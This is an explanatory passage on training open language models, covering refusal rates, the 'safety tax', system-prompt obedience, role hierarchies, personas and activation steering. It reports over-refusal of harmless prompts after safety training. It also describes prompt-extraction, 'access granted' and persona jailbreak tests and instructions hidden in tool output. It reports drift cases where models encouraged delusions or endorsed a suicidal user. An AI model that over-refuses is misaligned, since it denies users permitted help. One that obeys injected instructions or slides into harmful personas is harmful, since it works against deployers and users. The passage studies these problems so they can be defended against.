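Turning on reasoning made the Hermes 4 and Qwen3 models clearly more permissive but hardly changed Cogito, another family that can run with or without reasoning. The training data may explain part of the effect in Hermes 4. About 3.5 million of its 5.1 million examples contained reasoning, and Nous Research collected many of these by keeping only attempts that passed an automatic check, such as a correct solution or valid code. A refusal would fail these checks, so the model learned to reason mostly from examples that ended in an answer. Nobody has tested this explanation,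 and it may not apply to Qwen3.

The small reversal in Hermes 4.3 amounts to about four of RefusalBench's 166 prompts, well within the test's margin of error, so it is best to treat the two modes as equal. Hermes 4.3 has a different base model, ByteDance's Seed 36B, and Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes a training run twice as large as Hermes 4's. Either difference could have made the non-reasoning mode more permissive.

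The download page labels the scores "% of Questions Answered", which is not quite what RefusalBench measures. It also lists Nous Research's previous best as 59.5, but Hermes 4 14B had already scored 74.3 in reasoning mode, so the new record is only 0.3 points higher.

gpt-oss also reasons before it answers, yet it scores near the bottom of RefusalBench, so a trace does not make a model permissive or strict by itself. The effect depends on what the developer trained the model to do in the trace. For a model with two modes, a refusal rate describes only the mode that the tester used, and a deployer who switches modes needs to test again.

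### What safety training can cost

The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Safety Tax* using s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers built from Alibaba's Qwen 32B Instruct. Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful requests in two ways. One set of examples paired every request with the same short reasoning trace and a direct refusal. The other came from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning about each request. The table gives the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, and the average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test.

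| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| s1.1-32B with short direct refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.8% | 56.3% |

Reasoning training alone more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Training on the direct refusals nearly eliminated these answers but lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. This probably happened because training on 1,000 copies of one short trace taught the model to stop reasoning early on every kind of question. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still complied with about three in ten harmful requests.

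Results on two other models varied more than Huang and colleagues' general conclusion suggests. With SafeChain, DeepSeek's distilled 32B model lost only one point on the science test, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The experiment also trained on refusals alone, after the reasoning training had ended. In Tülu 3, the safety examples were part of a much larger mix and hardly affected other skills. The comparison tentatively suggests, since Tülu 3 is not a reasoning model, that much of the loss in other skills comes from showing the model only refusals for a whole stage of training. Results since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) show that the loss can be close to zero, although the survey defines the safety tax as a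 loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause.

### A thousand reasoned refusals

The STAR-1 dataset has the same number of examples as each of Huang's sets, but Wang and colleagues selected them far more strictly. They began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources, and removing duplicates left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm, and the team wrote a policy for each. DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with the policy for its category and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.

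GPT-4o scored each example out of ten for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues took the 2,368 examples that scored ten on all three and cut them to 1,000, keeping a balance of subjects and sources. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on those 1,000 examples took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

The table shows the effect on DeepSeek's five distilled models. "Safe" is the average share of answers that a guard model judged safe on four tests of harmful requests. "Reasoning" is the average accuracy on five tests.

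| Model | Safe, before | Safe, after | Reasoning, before | Reasoning, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

Safety scores rose by 40 points on average, and reasoning scores fell by 1.1. All five models were safer than their Instruct versions. The small changes in reasoning are uncertain, partly because one of the five tests has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes its score by more than three points.

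Two features of the experiment may have kept the loss to only 1.1 points. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a fifth of the one Huang and colleagues used. All five models had also been trained on output from R1, which generated the STAR-1 traces, so the new examples resembled text the models already produced. Huang and colleagues suspected a similar effect when DeepSeek's model lost so little from training on SafeChain, whose traces came from another model in the same family. A model unrelated to the one that generated its training traces may lose more.

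The traces helped most in the smallest models. When Wang and colleagues deleted them and trained on the bare refusals, safety after training fell from 90.3% to 54.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 94.6% to 89.5% for Llama 8B. Ordinary Instruct models were safer when trained without the traces. Llama 8B Instruct reached 97.7% with bare refusals and 91.4% with reasoned ones. Refusal examples seem to work best in the format the model normally uses.

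The quality of the examples also mattered more than their number. Averaged over the two models tested, training on the 1,000 best examples led to safety scores 20.9 points higher than training on the 40,000 in SafeChain. Another 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had scored lower did 11.9 points worse than the best ones.

STAR-1 contains only harmful requests, and models trained on it refused too much. Two of them answered just 68.9% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. To correct this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into harmless ones with a similar structure and had R1 answer them. Adding these examples raised the share of harmless prompts answered to 78.1%, but safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

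### Protecting reasoning during training

Some methods limit the damage by changing the training itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning and trains the rest on refusals. It also cites evidence that shorter reasoning in the safety examples gives a better balance between safety and reasoning. This need not conflict with the poor result of the direct refusals above, because a short argument about a particular request, unlike a fixed refusal, still gives the model practice in reasoning.

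Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning tasks together and correct each step when the two conflict. They define the safety tax as

*T* = max(0, *J*(before) − *J*(after))

where *J* is the model's average score on reasoning tasks. At each step, they calculate one gradient for safety, *g*ₛ, and one for reasoning, *g*ᵣ. If the product *g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ is negative, the safety update would make the model worse at reasoning, so they replace *g*ₛ with

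*g*ₛ − (*g*ₛ · *g*ᵣ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²) *g*ᵣ

This removes the part of the safety gradient that works against reasoning and keeps the rest. For example, if a model had only two weights, with reasoning gradient *g*ᵣ = (0, 1) and safety gradient *g*ₛ = (3, −2), their dot product would be −2 and the corrected safety gradient would be (3, 0). The safety update would still change the first weight but would no longer push the second in the direction that works against reasoning. GOAL used the same kind of projection on harmless lookalikes.

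The safety gradient comes from four rewards. A second model checks whether the trace assesses the request's safety, whether the trace and answer are free of harmful content, whether the answer agrees with the trace, and whether a refusal offers a useful alternative. Sun and colleagues tested the method on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters and report safer answers and fewer false refusals than earlier methods, with no loss of general reasoning.

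The mathematics rules out harm from the safety update only approximately, for small steps, and only on the kinds of reasoning tasks in the training data. When the two gradients conflict strongly, the correction also removes much of the safety signal. Sun and colleagues therefore favour reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, but the examples they pass over may be the ones that exercise the abilities most at risk. A developer who uses the method should test the model on reasoning tasks unlike any in its training data.

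## Making the model follow its system prompt

Refusals trained into the weights are present in every deployment that uses those weights, while a system prompt sets rules for a single deployment and can be written quickly by whoever runs the model. The system prompt is text in the same sequence of tokens as the user's messages. No software enforces its rules, and the model gives it priority only to the extent that it has been trained to.

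### One conflict from template to answer

*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a conflict that is easy to miss. A system prompt tells an assistant to write sales emails to prospective customers, ask for a product description if the user has not given one, and not engage with other topics. The user then complains of being unable to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for a cold email to Tim Cook requesting help, which conflicts with the system prompt because a cold email asking for help is not a sales email.

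In the chat template for gpt-oss, this conversation would have three parts before the model's turn. A system message gives the model's identity, the date and how much it should reason. A developer message holds what most other templates put in the system prompt, here the rules about sales emails. The user's message follows, and then a marker opens the assistant's turn. The model writes its reasoning trace in an analysis channel. In a good trace, the model would recognize that the user has no product to sell, find the rule for this case and conclude that the developer's rule takes priority. It would then open a second channel for the final answer and ask what the user wants to sell.

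Mu and colleagues show how two models answered this request. GPT-4o offered to help with sales emails and asked for a product and a prospect. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote the email to Tim Cook.

Some templates make the conflict harder to resolve. DeepSeek-R1's template puts the system prompt at the start of the conversation without marking it, so the model can only tell from the wording that the text came from the deployer. Mu and colleagues take this as a sign that following system prompts was not a priority for DeepSeek.

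### Training on conflicts

Training a model on such cases requires many different system prompts. Mu and colleagues collected 1,850 that people had written for real assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the checkable rules in each prompt, then wrote about five user messages that fitted the rules and five that conflicted with at least one. The fitting messages were meant to keep the model from learning to refuse every request. GPT-4o answered all 18,497 messages, and these answers became examples for SFT, along with about 130,000 from other datasets.

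For DPO, they kept GPT-4o's answers to about 10,000 of the messages as the preferred ones and took the rejected ones from Mistral 7B, which breaks system prompts more often. Mistral's answers are probably worse in other ways too, and DPO also trains the model on those differences. Another 10,000 pairs isolate obedience to the system prompt better, because the rejected answer responds to the same user message but follows a different system prompt.

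The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with three other models for comparison. The conflict test has 239 handwritten cases, some of which contain no conflict. The distraction test fills the conversation with examples of an unrelated task. In the attack test, human players try to trick the model into revealing a secret code or granting access without it. The last column covers precise system prompt instructions that nobody contradicts. Higher scores are better in every column.

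| Model | Conflicts | Distractions | Attacks | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3 | 61.9 | 55.5 | 66.2 |
| with SFT | 50.6 | 29.2 | 77.1 | 64.3 |
| with DPO | 72.0 | 83.3 | 46.9 | 77.0 |
| with SFT, then DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 78.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.4 | 48.2 | 71.8 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 56.4 | 74.7 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 93.8 |

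SFT alone made the model more resistant to attacks but cut its distraction score by more than half, perhaps because most of the SFT examples were single exchanges. DPO alone raised the distraction score but made the model less resistant to attacks, probably because only the SFT data included attacks. After both, a small open model scored above GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained on a role hierarchy. However, its lead on the conflict test is only 2.5 points, well within the margin of error, and GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and also graded that test.

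#### Rewarding the higher role

Reinforcement learning needs a grader that can identify which instruction should take priority, and many language models are bad at this. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers. When the system prompt and the user conflicted, the judges tended to rate the answer that followed the user higher. On examples taken from an earlier test of such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who uses one of them as a grader could train the model to ignore its system prompt.

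A program can avoid this problem if the instructions are simple enough to check. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes preference pairs built from two instructions for processing a text. For example, the system prompt might ask for capital letters and the user might ask for the words in reverse order. A short Python program carries out each instruction, and the two outputs become the preferred and rejected answers without anyone having to judge them.

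In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) built a reinforcement learning dataset of conflicts between instructions from different roles, and generated new attacks during training. They warn that a model can learn to refuse too much, since a refusal rarely breaks a system prompt's rules. Their training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and helpfulness on general safety tests improved. GPT-5-Mini is closed, but OpenAI released the dataset, so developers of open-weight models can train on it too.

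#### Amplifying the system prompt

People who run the weights themselves can also strengthen a system prompt without any training. In classifier-free guidance, the software calculates the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the system prompt and once without it. It then scores each token by

log *p*(without) + γ (log *p*(with) − log *p*(without))

and converts the scores back into probabilities. With γ = 1 the system prompt has its normal effect, and a larger γ exaggerates it. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, one that starts a reply within the rules and one that starts a reply outside them. With the system prompt each has a probability of 50%, and without it the first has only 10%. Setting γ to 2 raises the first token's probability to 90%.

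This method raised the original Llama model's conflict score from 47.3 to 57.7, but the version trained with SFT and DPO gained only 1.3 points. The method also roughly doubles the computation per token.

### The role hierarchy in gpt-oss

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank instructions by role, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. It collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the model to follow the one from the higher role. The distinction between system and developer matters when one company hosts the model and another builds a product on it. The host writes the system message and its customer writes the developer message, so the host can set rules that the customer should not be able to override.

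The table compares the results with o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI hosts. Each figure is the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-priority message.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the system prompt secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resist saying "access granted" | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
| Avoid a phrase banned in the system message | 91.2% | 79.3% | 93.7% |
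| Protect a password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Avoid a phrase banned in the developer message | 90.9% | 66.1% | 91.2% |
| Protect a password in the developer message | 100.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

gpt-oss-120b trails o4-mini most at keeping the system prompt secret. Users extracted it in 16.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% for o4-mini. gpt-oss-20b trails most on the "access granted" test, where it scored 27.8 points below o4-mini. OpenAI could not explain why the open models did worse, since they resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. It concluded that adding rules to the system message may be less effective at stopping jailbreaks of gpt-oss, but noted that developers can fine-tune the model to resist the attacks they meet. All six tests set a message against the user, so they did not cover conflicts between the system message and the developer message, which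 matter most to a host.

### How open models handle conflicts in 2026

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 19 closed and 13 open-weight model configurations on conflicts between a system prompt and a user. Closed models followed the system prompt in 88.7% of cases on average, and open models in 78.6%. The gap was wider when the conflicting instruction was hidden in text that a tool returned, such as an email or a web page. Closed models ignored the hidden instruction 79.3% of the time, and open models 55.5%.

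The averages hide large differences between open models. The table's two middle columns cover only users who openly ask the model to break a rule. A reinforced rule includes an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

| Model | Weights | Kept to system prompt, overall | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Ignored instructions in tool text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 98.3% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
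| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 95.6% | 93.5% | 100.0% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 93.1% | 91.9% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 86.3% | 80.1% | 99.1% | 71.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 79.8% | 73.8% | 96.0% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 71.1% | 70.1% | 88.6% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | Open | 60.4% | 33.1% | 70.6% | 5.4% |

Gemma 4, a fairly small open model, can do as well as leading closed ones. Reinforcing the rule with a few more sentences in the system prompt raised average obedience across all 32 configurations from 78.3% to 93.2%. Also dictating the exact refusal lowered the average to 85.0%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell to 41.1%. Part of this drop may come from refusals in the wrong words, because the model then had to both keep the rule and give the prescribed refusal.

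#### Position and role

A system prompt has a different role from a user's message, but it also comes first and often carries a label such as "operator policy". In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated the effects of role, position and label. They gave 14 open-weight models short instructions that could not all be followed, such as two different ways to capitalise a field name, and changed only where each instruction appeared. Programs scored almost 1.9 million replies.

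When the system message began with an operator's instruction and a conflicting instruction came later, Qwen3 models followed the operator in 6% to 17% of the replies that followed either instruction, and Qwen3.5 models did so in 12% to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which received the operator's instruction in the developer message, followed it in 63% and 76%. Some gpt-oss replies took no action, and counting those as failures lowers the figures to 35% and 51%.

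Qwen does worse here than in the tests by McCauley and colleagues, possibly because the type of conflict is different. A ban on a word is clearly a rule, but a request for a certain style of capitals may only be a default that many deployers would be happy for users to change. Deployers who want a rule to hold should therefore say that users cannot change it. Laddha and colleagues also gave each instruction a priority number. The largest Qwen3.5 model followed the higher-priority instruction in 75.7% of decided replies without reasoning and 95.4% with it.

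On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the operator's instruction less often, by 6 to 49 percentage points, when it was in the real system message than when the same labelled text opened a user message. The models' templates also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, which may have drawn attention away from the instruction. Deployers building agents should test the instruction in more than one position.

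The models rarely pointed out a conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged, so neither the deployer nor the user would normally learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

A model can also represent the conflict internally and still follow the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, and that its activations showed in advance which instruction it would follow. Adding a suitable direction to those activations made the model follow the system prompt 53.0% of the time, up from 13.2%. The experiment covered only four conflicts, all about formatting, wording or style.

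### More rules and longer conversations

Mu and colleagues collected real system prompts and found that they contained 5.1 rules on average. To test whether models can follow more rules at once, they added between one and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to the prompt for a text adventure game. The user's messages triggered the rules without contradicting them. All five models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules rose to 20.

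Some decline is unavoidable when the model has to follow every rule. If it follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of five rules 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and all of 20 rules 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A fall almost to zero suggests that the rules also interfere with one another. Laddha and colleagues found no consistent effect from raising the number of instructions from two to 12, but that test used only ten sets of instructions.

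Models also follow instructions less reliably as conversations get longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested whether models kept following instructions for up to 50 turns, and they gradually became less likely to follow even a single instruction from the first turn. Accuracy fell by up to 12% over the conversation in three of the test's set-ups, and models struggled more when new instructions kept arriving than when they received them all at once.

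Conflict between the user and the system prompt makes the problem worse. *IHDec* (2026) reports the lowest obedience in conversations where the user had contradicted the system prompt twice. Once the model has answered in the user's preferred format, that answer becomes an example for the next one. Mu and colleagues found a similar effect with examples of an unrelated task. These distracted the model more when they appeared as earlier exchanges than when they were all in one user message, and the effect grew with the number of exchanges. Deployers whose users hold long conversations should therefore test whether the model follows its rules at the fiftieth message as well as the first.

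### Hermes and the empty system prompt

Hermes takes its character from the system prompt. When Teknium and colleagues left the system prompt of the 405-billion-parameter Hermes 3 empty and asked the model who it was, it replied as if it had amnesia, describing itself looking around in confusion and saying "I don't know who I am." Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, built from the same base model, has a default assistant persona from Meta's training. Anyone who deploys Hermes 3 has to write a system prompt, even if it says only that the model is a helpful assistant.

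Despite this sensitivity, Hermes follows precise instructions less reliably than Qwen3. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The largest Hermes 4 scored 81.5 with reasoning and 84.9 without, while Qwen3 235B scored 91.4 and 91.2. The gap was wider for the smallest Hermes 4, which is built on Qwen3 14B. It scored 74.8 with reasoning, while Alibaba's own version of Qwen3 14B scored 91.6. Hermes 4 scored lower even though Nous Research had included tasks like IFEval's in its training data, such as making every *n*th word French.

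This may be partly because a developer has to balance several goals. During training, the IFEval score of the 70-billion-parameter Hermes 3 rose from 81.3 after the third pass through the data to 86.6 after the fourth. Scores on two groups of general tests fell during the fourth pass, so Nous Research released the version from the third pass.

The evidence that Hermes is easier to steer is less exact. Teknium and colleagues gave several models a system prompt against flattery. Most became less polite on the surface, while Hermes 4 also changed how it reasoned about the user. When they replaced "assistant" with "me" in the chat template, Hermes 4 often began to write in the first person, as a peer. The developer chose these examples, and they concern character more than rules.

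Qwen3 235B shows the opposite pattern. It follows exact instructions very well when nothing contradicts them, but it had the lowest score in the table of conflicts above. A deployer who picks a model by its IFEval score could therefore end up with one that formats every answer correctly but stops following the system prompt's rules as soon as a user objects.

### Who the system prompt restrains

A system prompt restrains people who can't edit it. Customers of a bank's chatbot can sometimes persuade it to break its rules, but they can't delete the rules, as the bank can. On a hosted version of gpt-oss, the host, the bank and the customer each write a different part of the conversation. Someone who runs gpt-oss on a laptop writes all of these parts and can change the system message as easily as the question, so the role hierarchy ranks that person's own instructions against each other.

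A model that follows its system prompt more reliably is also more useful to deployers with bad intentions. A model trained to stay on task for a bank will also do so for a fraudster whose system prompt tells it to pose as the bank and ask for card details. OpenAI recognised part of this risk when it noted that developer messages could be used to get around gpt-oss's guardrails. It responded with a system message that outranks developer messages, but this works only when the host is honest. If the host is dishonest, the model's trained refusals are the only protection inside it.

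Deployers should keep passwords out of the system prompt and use ordinary software to check them before the model replies, because the model cannot reveal a password it never received. Software should also enforce permissions. If a customer service agent must not issue refunds above $100, the payment system should reject larger ones, even if the model has agreed to them.

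## Giving the model a persona and keeping it stable

Deployers often use the system prompt to set a persona as well as rules. A developer can instead train the model to take on a character described in writing. Anyone who runs the weights can also use activation steering, which adjusts the model's activations while it generates text.

A system prompt takes only a few sentences to write and works immediately. Training takes GPU time and normally produces a model with one character, so *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls it impractical for services that keep switching personas. Steering needs no further training, and its strength is easy to change. But someone has to find the right adjustment to the model's activations for each trait, and hosted services rarely give customers access to those activations.

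### Personas in the system prompt

A persona in the system prompt has to override the default character from post-training, which is hardest when the persona is unusual. The default also tends to return as a conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds.

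One proposed cause of persona drift is attention decay. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the system prompt may receive less of it as the conversation grows. A 200-token persona makes up half of a 400-token conversation but only 1% of a 20,000-token one. Attention does not depend only on length, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) presents this explanation as a hypothesis. The paper adds that a tendency to please the user may make the drift worse.

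Hermes 4, which takes its character from the prompt, interrupted its answers with disclaimers less often than the models it was compared with. Teknium and colleagues tested it on fictional role-play, a simulated distressed user, questions about the model itself and political analysis. In adversarial role-play, DeepSeek-R1 tended to narrate the scene like a game master, while Hermes 4 spoke as the character. When asked to imitate an author, Hermes 4 picked up some of the author's rhythm and word choice, but other open models mostly borrowed the author's subjects.

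Changing the role label from "assistant" to "me", together with a suitable system prompt, gave Hermes 4 a first-person voice and reduced its disclaimers. A likely reason is that the new label removed a cue for the default character. A deployer whose software uses the wrong template could therefore change a persona by accident. These are the developer's own observations, reported without scores.

### Training a written character

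AI companies train characters into their assistants but publish few details about how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open implementation of this training in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 personas, including a sarcastic, a poetic, a loving and a deliberately harmful one, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

For each persona, they wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous character's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease gently. The training then had two stages:

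1. **Distillation.** A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The student model answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
2. **Introspection.** The student wrote 10,000 texts about its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then learned from them through SFT.

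The introspection texts add details that are absent from the constitution. For instance, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name was an acronym beginning with "Low-key".

To test how deeply models had adopted their new personas, Maiya and colleagues told them to stop role-playing and answer naturally. They added eight versions of this instruction to 500 prompts, and a classifier tried to recognise the persona in each answer. Models given a persona through the system prompt often reverted to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Character training preserved it best on average. Whether this persistence is desirable depends on the product, since a companion app may need its character to stop role-playing when a user sincerely asks.

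In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary voice, and the trained model then had to continue the conversation. The classifier's F1 score measured how well the trained model returned to its character. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the classifier recognises the intended personas more accurately. Adding introspection raised it from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

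A language model also compared pairs of answers for coherence. The table shows how often it preferred the character-trained model.

| Character training compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Steered answers were sometimes so exaggerated that they stopped making sense. The lead over prompting is unclear for Gemma, where the standard error is 6.2 points. GLM 4.5 Air was both the judge and the teacher whose answers the students were trained to imitate, so its scores may be biased towards them.

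Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability for personas that aren't meant to mislead. This is roughly right for Llama and Gemma, but Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with a loving one, while its score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than ten points. Developers can expect some abilities to change even when the average hardly does.

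The same recipe may not work on every model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to train caution into newer models. With the best constitution, Gemma 4 31B went from almost never showing the desired behaviour to showing it slightly more often than its prompted teacher. On one of the main test sets, no constitution changed Qwen3.5 9B's behaviour much. Constitutions phrased as plain statements worked best on all four models tested.

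Later training can also weaken a persona. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes a model's task scores steadier across personas but can make it less faithful to the persona it is given. This kind of training rewards correct answers, so the model gains nothing by staying in character. Part of the evidence compares model families that also differ in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

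### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to measure and control traits such as flattery. Researchers find a persona vector much as they find a refusal direction. They use system prompts to make a model show a trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then subtract the average activations:

*v* = μ(answers with the trait) − μ(answers without it)

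Each average covers the activations of all the answer tokens at one layer. To strengthen the trait, the software adds α*v* to every token's activations at that layer, where α sets the strength. Subtracting the vector weakens the trait.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) mapped 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using a judge to score how strongly each trait appeared from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained little from it, "steerable" if it started lower and rose by at least 10 points, and "intractable" if steering did not work.

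| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Primary school teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agent at work (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

Only 18 general traits are counted for gpt-oss because the model refused to write the examples needed for another. OpenAI's training seems to have fixed more of the model's character in place, both for and against particular traits. Steering produced its largest gains on exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them), which developers usually try to remove.

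A full search for the best layer and strength takes around ten GPU-hours per trait, or about 530 for the whole list on one model. That is a small amount of compute for a developer, but it is slow for routine checks. Zeng and colleagues also used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so it graded its own answers. They compared it with another judge on only three traits.

Persona vectors can also help a developer screen training data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the corresponding trait. They proposed measuring where training examples lie along the vector before training. The developer can then inspect or leave out a dataset that lies far towards sycophancy, for example. This could catch examples that look harmless to a reader. In the same work,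 fine-tuning on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made a model more likely to express malice.

### The Assistant Axis

A model has thousands of possible characters, and Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one direction that separates the default assistant from the rest. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The axis is

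*a* = μ(default assistant) − μ(role-playing answers)

An answer whose activations lie far along *a* resembles the default assistant. Lu and colleagues also used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differed most, without labelling which one was the assistant. This direction was close to *a*, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The largest difference between the roles was therefore roughly how much they resembled the assistant.

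Part of this axis exists before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along it, the models increasingly described themselves as people in helpful jobs, such as therapists or consultants. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found working persona vectors early in the pretraining of OLMo 3. Post-training seems to select and strengthen a character from material the model already has, which would explain why the model can still adopt other characters.

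#### Which conversations cause drift

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each kind of subject. All three models stayed close to the assistant persona when coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. This suggests that the subject of a conversation matters at least as much as its length. Changing the subject can also return a model to the assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen played a dealer in inside information and answered unethical questions, but after several ordinary how-to questions it returned to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

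Some of the drift was dangerous. Qwen supported one simulated user's growing delusions and encouraged another's isolation. Llama endorsed a suicidal user's wish to leave the world behind. These were selected cases with simulated users, so they show that such responses can happen, but not how often.

#### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues then limited how far the activations could move from the assistant, a method they call activation capping:

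*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If an activation is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and moves the activation up to 5. If it is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

They capped eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. These jailbreaks had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so about a quarter to a third would still work.

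Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same tests, so capping may help less on new tests. Because they set the threshold near the assistant's average position, capping probably changes many ordinary answers slightly. None of the ability tests measured whether a capped model can still play a villain convincingly. None of the models used reasoning during the tests.

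### Drift in long coding sessions

Coding agents work through sessions far longer than 15 turns. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions from volunteers. Their main comparison of 23 models used one session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points, they copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session.

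They asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant), which gives a drift gap of

Δ = mean score after filler − mean score after the real session

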